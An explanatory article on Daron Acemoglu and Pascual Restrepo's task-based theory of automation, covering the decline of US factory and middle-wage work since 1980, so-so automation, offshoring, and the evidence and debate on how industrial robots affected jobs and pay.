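# Acemoglu on automation, offshoring and the decline of blue-collar work, and whether the pattern will recur with AI

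## What happened to blue-collar work after 1980?

Blue-collar work is manual work for wages: making things in factories, building, repairing, driving and moving goods. In the United States and most other rich countries, it employs a smaller share of workers than it did half a century ago. Since about 1980, the pay of men with little schooling, who rely on it most, has fallen far behind the pay of graduates. Economists attribute this to new machines, imports from low-wage countries, weaker trade unions and a minimum wage that lagged behind prices, but they differ on how much each contributed. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attributes most of this to machines. He shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for separate research on political institutions and prosperity. With Pascual Restrepo, now at Yale, he has developed a theory of how automation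 can lower some people's wages even while it raises output. He now applies it to artificial intelligence, which he thinks could do similar damage if companies build it mainly to replace people.

### Factory jobs

Manufacturing has the best long-run data of any part of blue-collar work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has monthly counts of manufacturing jobs going back to 1939, and they peak in June 1979. The most recent figure below is preliminary and comes from the bureau's monthly jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2026).

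| Month | US manufacturing jobs | Share of all nonfarm jobs |
|---|---|---|
| June 1979 | 19.55 million | about 22% |
| January 2000 | 17.28 million | about 13% |
| February 2010 | 11.45 million | about 9% |
| October 2026 | 12.68 million | 8% |

Manufacturing's share of jobs began to fall long before the number of manufacturing jobs did. Leaving aside the Second World War, the share peaked at 32% in May 1953, when factories employed 16.3 million people. Over the next 26 years, factories added more than three million jobs, but their share of jobs fell by about ten percentage points because employment grew faster in the rest of the economy. The relative decline of factory work therefore began before the industrial robot, the personal computer and the Chinese export boom. Around 1980, the number of factory jobs stopped growing and pay for the least educated men began to fall.

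The fall after 1979 was also uneven. The recessions of the early 1980s removed almost 2.9 million factory jobs by the end of 1982, and for the rest of the century the total moved between 16.7 and 18.1 million. Factory employment collapsed after 2000. Three million jobs were lost between the summer of 2000 and early 2004, half a million more by the end of 2007, and another 2.3 million in the financial crisis and its aftermath. Factory employment fell in all five recessions between 1979 and 2019 and never fully regained its earlier level. The collapse after 2000 coincided with the surge of imports from China, and a technology that spreads gradually does not easily explain so sudden a drop.

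Manufacturing employment has risen slightly in recent months. In the October report it was 101,000 jobs above a low in December 2025, and Smith (2026), in *November Jobs Report*, gives a further gain of 13,000 for November. Menzie Chinn, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, is doubtful about the increase. In *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?*, Chinn (2026) points out that a separate series from the payroll company ADP is roughly flat over the same months. Even in the official figures, the number of production workers has barely recovered. Total manufacturing employment can grow without more production jobs because it also includes engineers, managers and sales staff.

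Manufacturing's share of employment also fell in other rich countries, at different speeds. In Britain it fell from roughly a quarter at the end of the 1970s to well under a tenth now, a steeper drop than in the United States. Germany's share fell too, but it is still about twice the American share. German firms use far more robots per worker than American firms do, which suggests that more automation need not mean greater factory job losses.

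### The hollowing out of the middle

Typists, bookkeepers, payroll clerks and bank tellers, whom counts of factory jobs leave out, also lost ground after 1980. Like machine operators and assemblers, they had earned wages near the middle of the range. Middle-wage occupations have shrunk as a share of employment, while the shares of high-wage occupations (managers, professionals and technicians) and low-wage occupations (carers, cleaners, kitchen staff and security guards) have grown. Economists call this job polarisation, or the hollowing out of the labour market.

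Maarten Goos and Alan Manning described the pattern in Britain in *Lousy and Lovely Jobs* (2007). With Anna Salomons, they later found it across sixteen western European countries, where the share of employment in middle-paid occupations fell by about nine percentage points between 1993 and 2010. That is hard to explain by causes specific to American politics or unions.

Restrepo (2025), in *How Computer Automation Transformed the Work Landscape*, tracks the jobs of American men and women without a college education from the 1960s to 2022. The share of these men in repetitive manual jobs, such as welding, machining and assembly, fell from 25% to 12%. The share of these women in repetitive office jobs, which include sales, order-taking and record-keeping, fell from 55% to 35%. The women's decline was larger in percentage points, though public debate has mostly been about men and factories.

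The result is visible in the October 2026 jobs report. Management and professional occupations account for 45% of employed Americans, service occupations for 16%, office and administrative support for 10%, and production occupations, the jobs that involve making things, for 5%. Transport and material moving employs 12.3 million people, compared with 8.2 million in production. Together with construction and repair, these two groups still make up about one worker in five, so blue-collar work in the broad sense is far from gone. Acemoglu's argument is mainly about production jobs and their clerical counterparts. Robots have been much less of a threat to roofers and plumbers.

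### Pay, and men who stopped working

Pay figures suggest that many of the people who left middle-paid jobs did not move up to better-paid ones. If most had, the hollowing out would have been harmless or even welcome. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the inflation-adjusted earnings of American men without a high-school degree have fallen by 15% since 1980. Over the same period, those of people with postgraduate degrees rose.

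Part of the 15% fall in real pay among men without a diploma may come from a change in who is in the group. Far fewer men leave school without a diploma now than in 1980, and those who still do are probably more disadvantaged than their predecessors. Comparing workers of the same age, sex and background reduces this problem but does not remove it. The size of the fall also depends on the price index, because a small difference in measured inflation adds up to several points of real pay over four decades. Neither correction is likely to make the change in these men's pay resemble that of postgraduates, and Acemoglu and Restrepo mainly set out to explain the gap between groups.

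The decline did not take the form of mass unemployment either. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, and in October the rate for production workers (3.6%, before seasonal adjustment) was lower than for the workforce as a whole. But the official rate counts people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks or are on temporary layoff. Men who have given up looking are left out because they are classed as outside the labour force. Among men aged 25 to 54, participation in the labour force has been falling since the 1970s or 1980s, and it has fallen furthest among those without degrees. Restrepo considers two explanations. Men may be discouraged by the jobs on offer, or they may have become comfortable enough to want less work, as John Maynard Keynes expected of a richer society. He thinks the second explanation is unlikely, and the pay figures support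 his view, since wages did worst among the men who withdrew most.

### Tasks, machines and foreign labour

Acemoglu's explanation starts from tasks rather than jobs or industries. A task is a piece of work that goes into making a product or service, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A bank teller, for example, hands out cash, checks documents, answers questions and sells accounts. A cash machine takes over only the first of these tasks, so the teller's job may shrink, change or disappear depending on which tasks remain and how much of that work customers want.

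Automation is technology that lets machines or software do tasks that people did before. Restrepo distinguishes mechanisation, an older form in which water, steam or electricity replaces muscle, from computer-controlled automation, in which a machine does complex work without a person guiding it. Computer-controlled automation sped up after the 1970s as microprocessors improved. He identifies its main forms as industrial robots, which weld and assemble; computer numerical control (CNC), in which a program steers the tools that cut metal and wood; and software for sales, logistics and clerical work.

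Much new technology doesn't automate anything. A new product, a new source of energy or a stronger material may take no task away from anyone, and a better crane only improves on a machine that had already replaced manual lifting. Much of Acemoglu's argument depends on this distinction, because he objects to technology that takes over people's tasks, not to technical progress in general.

Some tasks were easy to automate because they were routine, meaning that they followed explicit rules a programmer could write down. Routine tasks need not be simple or dull. Machining a part to a fine tolerance takes a person years to learn, yet the sequence of cuts can be programmed. Driving through traffic is easy for most adults, but nobody could state the rules fully enough for the machines of the 1980s. Routine tasks were common in middle-paid factory and office jobs, which is the usual explanation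 for why those jobs declined relative to higher- and lower-paid ones.

Firms can also offshore tasks, moving work once done at home to workers abroad, as when an American carmaker has its wiring assembled in Mexico and builds the car in Michigan. In import competition, foreign firms outsell domestic ones, as when a Chinese furniture maker takes the customers of a factory in North Carolina. The two may feel much alike to a worker who loses a job, but offshoring is economically closer to automation because the employer survives, saves money and may expand the work it keeps. Import competition can close the whole plant, eliminating even jobs that no machine could have done. American clothing factories, which have faced both, employed just 71,200 people in October 2026.

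The labour share is the part of national or industry income paid to workers, with the rest going to the owners of capital. If a factory adds $100 million of value to its materials in a year and pays its workers $60 million, its labour share is 60%. When a machine takes over tasks, some of what the firm used to pay in wages goes to the machine's owner, so economists look for a falling labour share as one sign of automation. The share fell in American manufacturing, retail and wholesale trade between 1980 and 2020, but the reasons are disputed.

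### Acemoglu's account

In Acemoglu's account, employers from about 1980 used robots, computer-controlled tools and software to take over routine tasks from workers without degrees, and to a lesser extent sent such tasks abroad. Displaced workers had to compete for the remaining work, which held down their pay, while much of the gain went to the owners of capital. Cheaper production should have made up for this by raising demand for workers in other tasks, but the savings were often too small. As he told Fortune (2026) in June, automation raises productivity only where machines do a task significantly more cheaply or better than people. Too few new kinds of work appeared in which people without degrees had an advantage. He does not regard any of this as inevitable, because companies and governments influence which technologies get built. In his latest popular article on the subject, *Automation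 Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* (*The Atlantic*, 28 July 2026), Acemoglu (2026) argues that AI can avoid widening inequality and polarising the labour market as digital technology did, but only if its development turns away from excessive automation and towards what he calls pro-worker AI.

Real pay fell for some groups, mostly men with little education, and many of them left the workforce. Americans as a whole did not become poorer, so "misery" is a strong word for what happened.

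Much of this account rests on other people's research. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, set out the idea that computers replace routine tasks, and Restrepo credits them with it. In a 2013 paper, Autor and David Dorn connected the idea to the growth of low-paid service work in American cities and towns. The same year, Autor, Dorn and Gordon Hanson published *The China Syndrome*, which established how badly Chinese imports had hurt some local labour markets. Acemoglu later worked with the three of them and Brendan Price on an estimate of the national job losses, so he co-wrote some of the best evidence for a cause other than automation. Joseph Zeira published an early version of the task model in 1998, and Acemoglu and Autor published an influential one in 2011.

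Acemoglu and Restrepo developed the theory that automation removes tasks while new tasks restore demand for labour. They also estimated what robots did to American jobs and wages, and argued that automation accounts for most of the change in the wage structure since 1980. Other economists dispute that last claim, about the size of automation's effect, more than the others, but they largely agree on the trends in jobs and pay.

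Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, contend that AI's capacity to extend human judgement and create new tasks is as important as its capacity to automate, but that firms and developers have poor incentives to pursue the former. Acemoglu has long held the underlying view. He told Fortune (2026) in August that steering technology towards complementing people has "been my bugbear for almost two decades".

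## How can a machine that raises output lower wages?

A machine lowers wages if it takes more work away from people than its savings create for them elsewhere. This can happen even as output per worker rises, because an employer's willingness to pay depends on what one more worker would add, not on the average. A warehouse that runs almost by itself has enormous output per worker but little use for another worker. Many people doubt that wages can fall this way for long. They reason that if a factory makes more with the same staff, each worker seems to be worth more, so competition between employers should push up pay. Acemoglu and Johnson call this belief the "productivity bandwagon" in *Rebalancing AI* (2023).

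### The older view: skill-biased technical change

For a long time most economists who studied pay used a model in which technology makes workers more productive and never replaces them. It goes back to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. The economy has two kinds of worker, graduates and non-graduates, and technology multiplies what each kind can produce. If it multiplies the output of graduates more, it is skill-biased. The pay gap then depends on a race between technology, which raises demand for graduates, and education, which raises their supply:

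ln(graduate wage ÷ other wage) = ((σ − 1) ÷ σ) × ln(graduate productivity ÷ other productivity) − (1 ÷ σ) × ln(number of graduates ÷ number of others)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers swap one kind of worker for the other. In 1992, Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy estimated it at about 1.4 for the United States. The model fit American data well. The graduate premium fell in the 1970s, when the supply of graduates grew quickly, and rose in the 1980s, when the supply grew more slowly.

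Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Unpacking Skill Bias, Automation, and New Tasks*, accept that record but find the model too restrictive. In the model, better technology raises everyone's real wage. When graduates produce more, demand for non-graduates' work also rises, so non-graduates can fall behind but cannot become poorer. The model can represent robots only as more productive capital, which also raises all wages. Yet real pay for men without a high-school diploma fell. A defender of the older view can attribute the fall to weaker unions or a lower minimum wage, but then technology is no longer the explanation.

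The model also requires a lot of productivity growth to produce a modest change in relative pay. With σ at 1.4, graduates must become about 40% more productive relative to others for the pay gap to widen by 10%. If graduates earn a third of national income, that alone adds around 11% to output. Since 1980 the gap has widened by much more than 10%, although productivity mostly grew slowly. And because the model distinguishes types of worker but not jobs or tasks, it cannot explain why clerks and machinists, in the middle of the pay range, lost ground to both managers and cleaners.

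### Who does each task

In the task model, production is a long list of tasks, and employers give each one to the worker or machine that does it most cheaply. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) illustrate this in *Tasks at work* with a smartphone. The tasks include designing it, making the chip, battery and screen, assembling them, checking the result, tracking stock and selling the phone. Craft workers, less skilled workers or robots could do the assembly.

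Employers compare the cost of the finished task, so a machine can replace a worker even if it is slower. Suppose a packer earns $30 an hour and fills 60 boxes, at 50 cents a box. A machine that costs $18 an hour and fills only 40 boxes costs 45 cents a box, a saving of 10%. Until someone invents such a machine, capital's productivity in packing is zero, and employers can't automate the task whatever the wage. In the model, automation is the rise in that productivity from zero to a positive number. Engineers expand the set of tasks that machines can do, and relative costs then determine which of those tasks employers automate.

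Automation affects the demand for labour in two opposite ways. Machines take over some of the tasks that workers did, which reduces demand for labour (the displacement effect). They also make production cheaper, so customers can buy more, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). Displacement depends on how many tasks machines take over, whereas the productivity effect depends on how much money they save. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker displaces that worker just as completely as one that costs almost nothing, but it raises demand for other tasks by less.

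New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines are a separate source of demand for labor, called the reinstatement effect. The X-ray machine made radiology an occupation, and smartphones with satellite positioning created jobs in ride-hailing and delivery.

### A worked example

The simplest version has one kind of worker, a fixed number of workers and a fixed stock of machines. It also has an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. When a task gets cheaper, buyers then take just enough more of it to leave total spending on it unchanged. Every task keeps a constant share of spending, so labour's share of income equals its share of tasks. Dividing the wage bill by the number of workers gives

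wage = labour's task share × output per worker

Suppose that output per worker is $100,000 a year and people do 60% of the tasks. The wage is $60,000. Machines then take over four points of tasks, leaving people with 56%. If s is the proportion of the cost of those tasks that machines save, the change in the wage is

change in ln(wage) = ln(56 ÷ 60) + 0.04 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − s))

Economists use logarithms here because the effects then add up, and for small changes the results are close to ordinary percentages. The displacement term is −0.069, so the loss of tasks alone lowers the wage by about 6.9% (6.7% in ordinary arithmetic). If machines save 10% of the cost of the four points, the productivity term is 0.004 and output rises by about 0.4%. If they save 75%, output rises by about 5.5%. The wage falls in both cases. The saving has to exceed about 82% before the wage rises. (The saving is an average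 over the whole switch, because wages fall and the rent on machines rises as tasks change hands.)

The threshold is so high because the saving applies to only 4% of costs, while the displacement affects all workers. One worker in fifteen has to find work in the remaining tasks and compete with the workers already doing them.

If new tasks for workers replace two percentage points of older machine work, labour's share recovers to 58%. Even if the new tasks add nothing to output, the wage is about 3.5% higher than it would be without them, and the saving needed for workers to break even drops from 82% to 57%.

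| Saving on the automated tasks | Output per worker | Wage, no new tasks | Wage, two points of new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $100,000 | $60,000 | – |
| 10% | $100,400 | $56,200 | $58,200 |
| 57% | $103,400 | $57,900 | $60,000 |
| 75% | $105,700 | $59,200 | $61,300 |
| 82% | $107,100 | $60,000 | $62,100 |
| 90% | $109,600 | $61,400 | $63,600 |

The column for new tasks is somewhat cautious. Output should rise too, because firms take up a new task only if it is worth more than it costs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) conclude in *Automation and New Tasks* that new tasks always raise both the demand for labour and labour's share of income, whereas automation always lowers that share and may lower demand. The number of new tasks varies a good deal between periods, which is one reason automation has sometimes coincided with rising wages.

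A better tool for an old task raises wages less reliably than a new task does. A lighter, sturdier hammer lets carpenters do more carpentry, but if customers want only a little more of it, the price of their work drops and much of the benefit goes to other people. In some cases the carpenters' own pay falls. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore object to calling every technology that works alongside people "augmenting", as if that settled its effect on wages. A new task avoids a glut of one kind of work by spreading the same hours over more kinds. Acemoglu made the same distinction in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), using the example of the podcast, which he said had greatly expanded the demand for news.

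### When capital can grow

The fixed stock of machines is the most important assumption in the example. When machines take on more tasks, the same stock has to cover more work, so its owners can charge more for it. In reality, high returns attract investment. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) starts from a version with fixed capital, in which automation can cut wages, and then lets capital accumulate.

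If investors supply any number of machines at an unchanged cost, the average worker's wage rises instead of falling. Competition makes firms pass on the whole saving, and since machines cost the same as before, the gain can only go to wages. In the example, a 10% saving, now measured at the original wage, raises the wage by about 0.75%, to $60,450. Output per worker rises by 8%, but only because the capital stock grows by about 19%, which someone has to fund by saving. Labour's share of income is 56%, the same as with fixed capital.

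Acemoglu and colleagues state that the average wage rises in proportion to the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, provided that capital is available at constant cost, markets are competitive, and doubling all inputs doubles output. Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning reached a similar conclusion in 2019, and it is the best theoretical argument against fears that automation will make workers in general poorer. The assumption about capital is disputed. Restrepo, Benjamin Moll and Lukasz Rachel have argued that automation raises the return on wealth even in the long run, which leaves less of the gain for wages. The supply of capital is also limited over a few years, because about two-thirds of the cost of an industrial robot goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain it, and a region cannot quickly train many more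 of them.

Even with unlimited capital, the average wage can rise while some workers suffer large losses. Suppose blue-collar workers hold 20 of labour's 60 points of tasks, all four automated points are theirs, and they cannot move into other work. If machines save 75% on those tasks, the average wage rises by about 10%, but blue-collar pay falls by about 6% while everyone else's rises by about 18%. Blue-collar workers would gain only if the saving exceeded 89%. The older model cannot produce this combination of higher output, higher average pay and lower real pay for one group, which is roughly what happened to American men without a diploma.

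Most displaced workers can do something else, which spreads the losses to other workers. A welder who takes a warehouse job loses less than one who stays unemployed, but adds to the competition for warehouse jobs. This can lower pay even for groups that have never worked near a robot. Acemoglu and colleagues call these ripple effects and include them in their full model.

The model's other simplifications affect the size of the result more than its direction. The model treats people and machines as perfect substitutes within a task, although carpenters need hammers and most machines need some attention. Acemoglu and colleagues also think that tasks are harder to substitute for one another than the example assumes. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, a group's wage falls by about 2% for each 1% of its tasks that it loses, before counting any growth in output. The effect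 of output growth on the wage also doubles. People can also respond to lower pay by working less, in which case part of the loss appears as lower employment.

Wages also affect what gets invented. In the 2018 model, research can go into automation or into new tasks for people. Automation makes labour cheaper, which reduces the incentive to automate further and makes inventing new tasks more attractive. The economy can therefore correct itself, unless capital becomes so cheap relative to labour that automating everything is profitable.

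### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology that replaces workers while saving little. The table's row with a 10% saving is an example. Output rises by about $400 per worker and the wage falls by about $3,800. Machine owners' income rises by about $4,200, most of which comes from lower wages rather than new output.

The usual examples are self-checkout tills and automated phone menus. Acemoglu told MIT News in 2022 that the self-checkout is "a labor-shifting device, rather than a productivity-increasing device". MIT's business school, Sloan, includes quality in its explanation of the idea, and callers tend to complain about the quality of phone menus. A firm can cut its costs by giving worse service, and its accounts don't record the loss to customers.

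Self-checkout is an awkward example of automation. Brookings reported complaints from retail workers that the machines had not automated anything and had simply passed the work to customers. They have a point, since scanning a tin of soup still takes a person as long as it did before. In the model's terms, the shop has replaced paid labour with a machine and some unpaid labour. The cashier still loses the task, and the true saving is even smaller than the shop's figures, which leave out the customer's time.

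A firm will adopt a machine for any saving, however small, so managers can choose so-so automation without making a mistake. A firm can also profit from automation that makes the economy as a whole worse off. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour at a well-paying plant but would produce only $24 worth elsewhere, and a machine can do the work for $28. The firm saves $2 an hour, but the economy loses $4 because it spends $28 on machinery to free labour worth $24. *Study* (Dizikes, 2026) reports research co-authored by Acemoglu which found that American firms since 1980 have often automated the jobs of people with such a wage premium. Acemoglu calls this "an inefficient targeting of automation". The guarantee that average pay will rise depends on competitive markets, and these wage premiums violate that condition.

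A poor machine can therefore be worse for workers than an excellent one that takes over the same tasks. Bloomberg's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025) describes so-so automation as Acemoglu's worst fear, ahead of AI that takes everyone's job, because AI that good would at least make the economy far more productive. But the comparison holds only if both machines take over the same number of tasks. A machine good enough to save 90% on one task will probably be good enough to take over many others, so displacement would grow along with the savings.

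### Tasks that go abroad

The model applies to offshoring with almost no change. Acemoglu and colleagues treat a new opportunity to assemble phones in Vietnam exactly as they treat new robots that could assemble them in America. Both have a displacement effect and a productivity effect. If the Vietnamese plant is only slightly cheaper, the result is so-so offshoring, and the displaced workers are likely to be worse off.

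The version of the example with plentiful capital applies here, since one American company can usually buy more foreign assembly without driving up the price. The equivalence also requires balanced trade. Americans have to pay for the assembly with exports, and if those come from particular industries, such as aircraft or farming, offshoring moves workers between industries in a way that a robot does not.

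The payment also goes to different people. Robot owners may live in the same country as the workers their robots displace, in which case their earnings count as part of its income, whereas the payment to Vietnam does not. If the four points of tasks in the example go abroad, labour still receives 56% of the value of the product, but national income excludes the 4% that foreigners earn, so labour's share of national income falls only to 58.3%. Offshoring can therefore hurt the same workers as much as automation while reducing the labour share by less.

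### Why the labour share falls even when wages do not

Automation can lower both wages and the labour share, so the two are often confused. It lowers an industry's labour share by giving machines more of the work, but wages also depend on how much the industry produces. Suppose a carmaker with $100 million of value added pays 60% of it in wages, then automates and cuts its prices. If its labour share falls to 56% but its value added grows by 20%, its wage bill rises from $60 million to $67.2 million. The carmaker can hire more people or pay them better, although its owners gain more than its workers.

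In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) work this out for industries that adopt robots, and add a composition effect. An industry that automates lowers its prices, takes customers from other industries, and needs more people for the tasks it has not automated. They think displacement will nearly always outweigh this effect within the industry. If robots save 30%, tasks make up two-thirds of the industry's costs, and labour earns 60% of what it spends on them, displacement is certain to outweigh the effect unless a 1% fall in price raises sales by about 8%. Few manufactured goods have demand that responsive, so industries that adopt robots should lose jobs relative to others, though not necessarily in absolute numbers.

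The same amount of automation also does more damage when people have fewer tasks left. In their formula, displacement equals the newly automated tasks divided by the tasks that people were still doing. Automating another 4% of an industry's tasks therefore displaces a fifteenth of the human work if people were doing 60% of the tasks, but a fifth if they were doing 20%. The national labour share does not have to follow the share in each industry, because spending can move towards services such as care and teaching, where wages make up most of the cost.

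## Did industrial robots reduce employment and pay?

Industrial robots probably reduced employment and pay in the United States, but they explain only a small part of the fall in factory employment. The main evidence is *Robots and Jobs*, in which Acemoglu and Restrepo compare places that had many workers in robot-using industries with places that had few. Between 1990 and 2007, employment and pay did worse where robots were more common. Studies of other rich countries mostly find no overall loss of jobs, and economists disagree about whether the United States was different or the American estimate is too high.

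### Comparing places

The International Federation of Robotics, the trade body that supplies most of the data, counts a machine as an industrial robot if it runs automatically, can be reprogrammed and can do several kinds of work. This definition includes welding arms but not looms or cranes. Between 1993 and 2007, the number of industrial robots in the United States grew by about one per thousand workers. Carmakers used 38% of all robots and electronics firms used 15%.

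Nobody had counted robots town by town, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how many each place was likely to have received. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people both live and work. For each zone, they multiplied each industry's share of local jobs by the number of robots that industry had added per thousand workers, then summed the results over 19 industries to get the zone's exposure to robots. If a fifth of a zone's workers make cars and carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers, the car industry contributes four robots per thousand workers to the zone's exposure. They also subtracted the robots that each industry would have added simply by growing.

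Acemoglu and Restrepo based this measure on robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. American adoption could reflect events that change employment by themselves. A carmaker might automate because its union had won a large pay rise, or stop buying robots because of a local recession. If robots spread through the same industries in all five European countries, the likely reason is that the robots had improved. Acemoglu and Restrepo left out Germany because it was so far ahead that it seemed a poor guide to American adoption. The local job shares date from 1970, before robots could have altered them.

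The comparison also accounts for differences between zones in education, age, race, the size of the manufacturing sector, Chinese imports and the number of routine jobs. It stops in 2007 to exclude the effects of the financial crisis.

The method works only if the exposed places would have followed the same path as the rest without robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked this against data from 1970 to 1990, before most of the robots arrived. Zones that later received more robots showed almost no difference in employment growth in that period (0.006 percentage points per robot, with a standard error of 0.07) and no clear difference in wage growth. A long-running local decline is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a separate shock could still have hit the same places after 1990.

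### What happened in the exposed places

One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of local people with a private-sector job by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. Exposure differed by about one robot per thousand workers between Omaha, a quarter of the way up the exposure ranking, and Pittsburgh, three quarters of the way up, and by about nine between Detroit and West Palm Beach, near the two ends.

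The employment figure works out at about six jobs lost per robot, which is high because most of the losses were outside manufacturing. Factories accounted for a little over a third of the local loss, or about two jobs per robot. That is fewer than the three workers whom a robot replaces in the tasks it takes over, according to the engineering estimates that Acemoglu and Restrepo use. Most of the other losses were in construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. Acemoglu, quoted in Brown's *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs*, says that displaced factory workers also "go and take other jobs from lower wage workers".

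Machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials lost the most jobs. Men's employment fell by 0.57 points per robot and women's by 0.34, and wages fell mainly for low and middle earners. About three quarters of the people who ended up without work left the labour force instead of looking for another job, which fits the wider withdrawal of less educated men from work. Even people with master's degrees or doctorates gained nothing locally. This surprised Acemoglu and Restrepo, who suggest that robots, unlike many computer technologies, do little to make highly educated people more productive.

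### From local losses to a national total

The local estimate compares places with one another, so it misses any benefit that robots brought to every place at once. When robots make it cheaper to build cars in Michigan, buyers in Nebraska save money and can spend it on something else. The profits go to shareholders all over the country. Both effects support jobs far from the factory, so the national loss should be smaller than the sum of the local ones.

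Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the difference with a model of trade between commuting zones. They assumed that a robot cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over by 30%, and chose the less certain values so that the model reproduced their local results. They then calculated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, roughly half the local effects. They advise more caution about the national figures than about the local ones, because the national figures depend on the model as well as the data.

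The number of industrial robots in the United States grew by about 120,000 between 1993 and 2007. The employment rate is a share of a population of about 200 million, so a fall of 0.2 percentage points is about 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per added robot. Over the same years, manufacturing employment fell by about 2.9 million, from 16.8 million to 13.9 million.

| Estimate for 1993–2007 | Jobs lost to robots | Relative to the fall in factory jobs |
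|---|---|---|
| Local losses simply added up | 756,000 | 26% |
| National estimate | 400,000 | 14% |
| Factory jobs within the national estimate | about 140,000 | 5% |

The last row is the fairest comparison but also the roughest. It assumes that factories' share of the loss was the same nationally as locally. On that assumption, robots account for about one in twenty of the factory jobs lost. Even in the row that attributes the largest share to robots, other causes account for three quarters of the fall.

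The effect on pay is also modest. A loss of 0.42% is about $250 a year on a wage of $60,000. The least educated probably lost more than average, but their loss would have to be many times the average to explain much of the 15% fall in real pay since 1980 among men without a high-school diploma. Extending the study to 2014 raises the wage loss to about 1% and leaves the job loss almost unchanged, at 420,000. Acemoglu's broader case about wages therefore depends on software and other machinery, which, in his later estimates, changed the wage structure far more than robots did.

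### Were there enough robots to matter?

In *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, a 2017 Economic Policy Institute report, Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens argued that the effect found in an early version of the study was small. Acemoglu and Restrepo had estimated the national effect at 0.18 to 0.34 points, which they converted into 360,000 to 670,000 lost jobs. Mishel and Bivens pointed out that even the higher number came to about 40,000 jobs a year, or 2% of the jobs the country was then adding annually.

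The two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than the report's title suggests. Acemoglu and Restrepo also wrote that the country had relatively few robots and that job losses had so far been limited. The institute's numbers are stronger evidence against newspaper stories that blamed blue-collar decline mainly on robots than against Acemoglu and Restrepo's findings.

Mishel and Bivens accepted the local estimates as high-quality work but rejected the national total. They argued that the model wrongly assumes full employment in both 1990 and 2007, and wages that depend only on supply and demand. They acknowledged that a more realistic model might show a larger loss. Robots move income from workers to owners, who save more of it, and the resulting drop in spending could eliminate more jobs. Their objection is therefore a reason to widen the range around 400,000 in both directions.

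Mishel and Bivens also noticed that places whose industries invested heavily in computers and other equipment did no worse than average, and in some estimates did better. Because companies spend far more on this equipment than on robots, they concluded that automation as a whole had been good for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo had expected the result because they do not class this equipment as automation. Neither reading is quite convincing, because spending on information technology includes both software that replaces clerks and computers that assist engineers, and a single total cannot separate the two.

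The institute still attributes weak pay mainly to policy decisions that gave employers more power over typical workers (Bivens and Zipperer 2024, *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*). The estimated effects of robots are small enough to be consistent with that explanation.

### The weight of the car industry

The results depend heavily on places that make cars. The car industry's share of local jobs explains 67% of the variation in robot exposure between zones, and a standard test of which industries drive the estimate gives cars between 50% and 90% of the weight. If something else hurt car towns after 1990, the method could count the harm as an effect of robots. Competition from Japanese and Korean carmakers is an obvious candidate, since they were taking customers from Detroit in those years.

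Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this in several ways. They allowed for exports from Japan, South Korea and Germany and for imports from Mexico, and the estimates hardly changed. When they removed the ten most exposed zones, seven of which are in Michigan, the employment effect grew from 0.45 to 0.57 points. The 0.45 differs a little from the main estimate of 0.39 because it uses the European measure directly. They also estimated the effects of robots in the car industry and all other robots separately. Car robots lowered the employment rate by 0.46 points and other robots by 0.37, a difference well within the margin of error.

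These tests make it unlikely that Detroit's troubles explain the whole result. But the estimate for other industries is much less precise than the one for cars, with a standard error of 0.12 against 0.07, so finding no difference between them is only mildly reassuring. One version of the wage estimate for other industries is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Outside car towns, there is fairly good evidence that robots reduced employment and weaker evidence that they reduced pay.

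No one counted robots locally, so the exposure measure serves as a proxy. Exposed zones have more of the specialist firms that install and program robots, which supports the measure. The industry data are rougher, because the International Federation of Robotics could not assign about 30% of robots to an industry and counts a robot from the 1990s as equal to a much more capable recent one.

### Other countries

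Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024), in *Will robot replace workers?*, review research on robots in other countries, most of which is less pessimistic. Graetz and Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. In industries that added more robots, productivity and average hourly wages rose and total employment did not clearly fall, but low-skilled workers fared worse. Comparing industries could not show the effects on shops and builders around a factory, where most of the American losses occurred.

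Later research also casts doubt on the size of the productivity gains. *Do robots boost productivity?* (Schneider, 2025) combines more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and finds at best a small gain, with strong signs that researchers and journals favour positive results. If that is right, many robots may be so-so automation.

Wolfgang Dauth and three co-authors applied the American study's method to German regions from 1994 to 2014. Robots reduced factory employment there too, but growth in service jobs made up for it. In an early version of their study, they estimated a loss of about two factory jobs per robot, close to the American figure. Factories in the two countries may therefore have responded similarly, but service jobs declined in exposed American areas and grew in German ones. German firms kept most of their existing workers and moved them to new tasks, which may have supported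 local services by protecting those workers' spending.

### Growing firms in a shrinking industry

Companies that buy robots usually hire more people afterwards. This is consistent with the American result, because those companies can take customers from their rivals, which may then need fewer workers.

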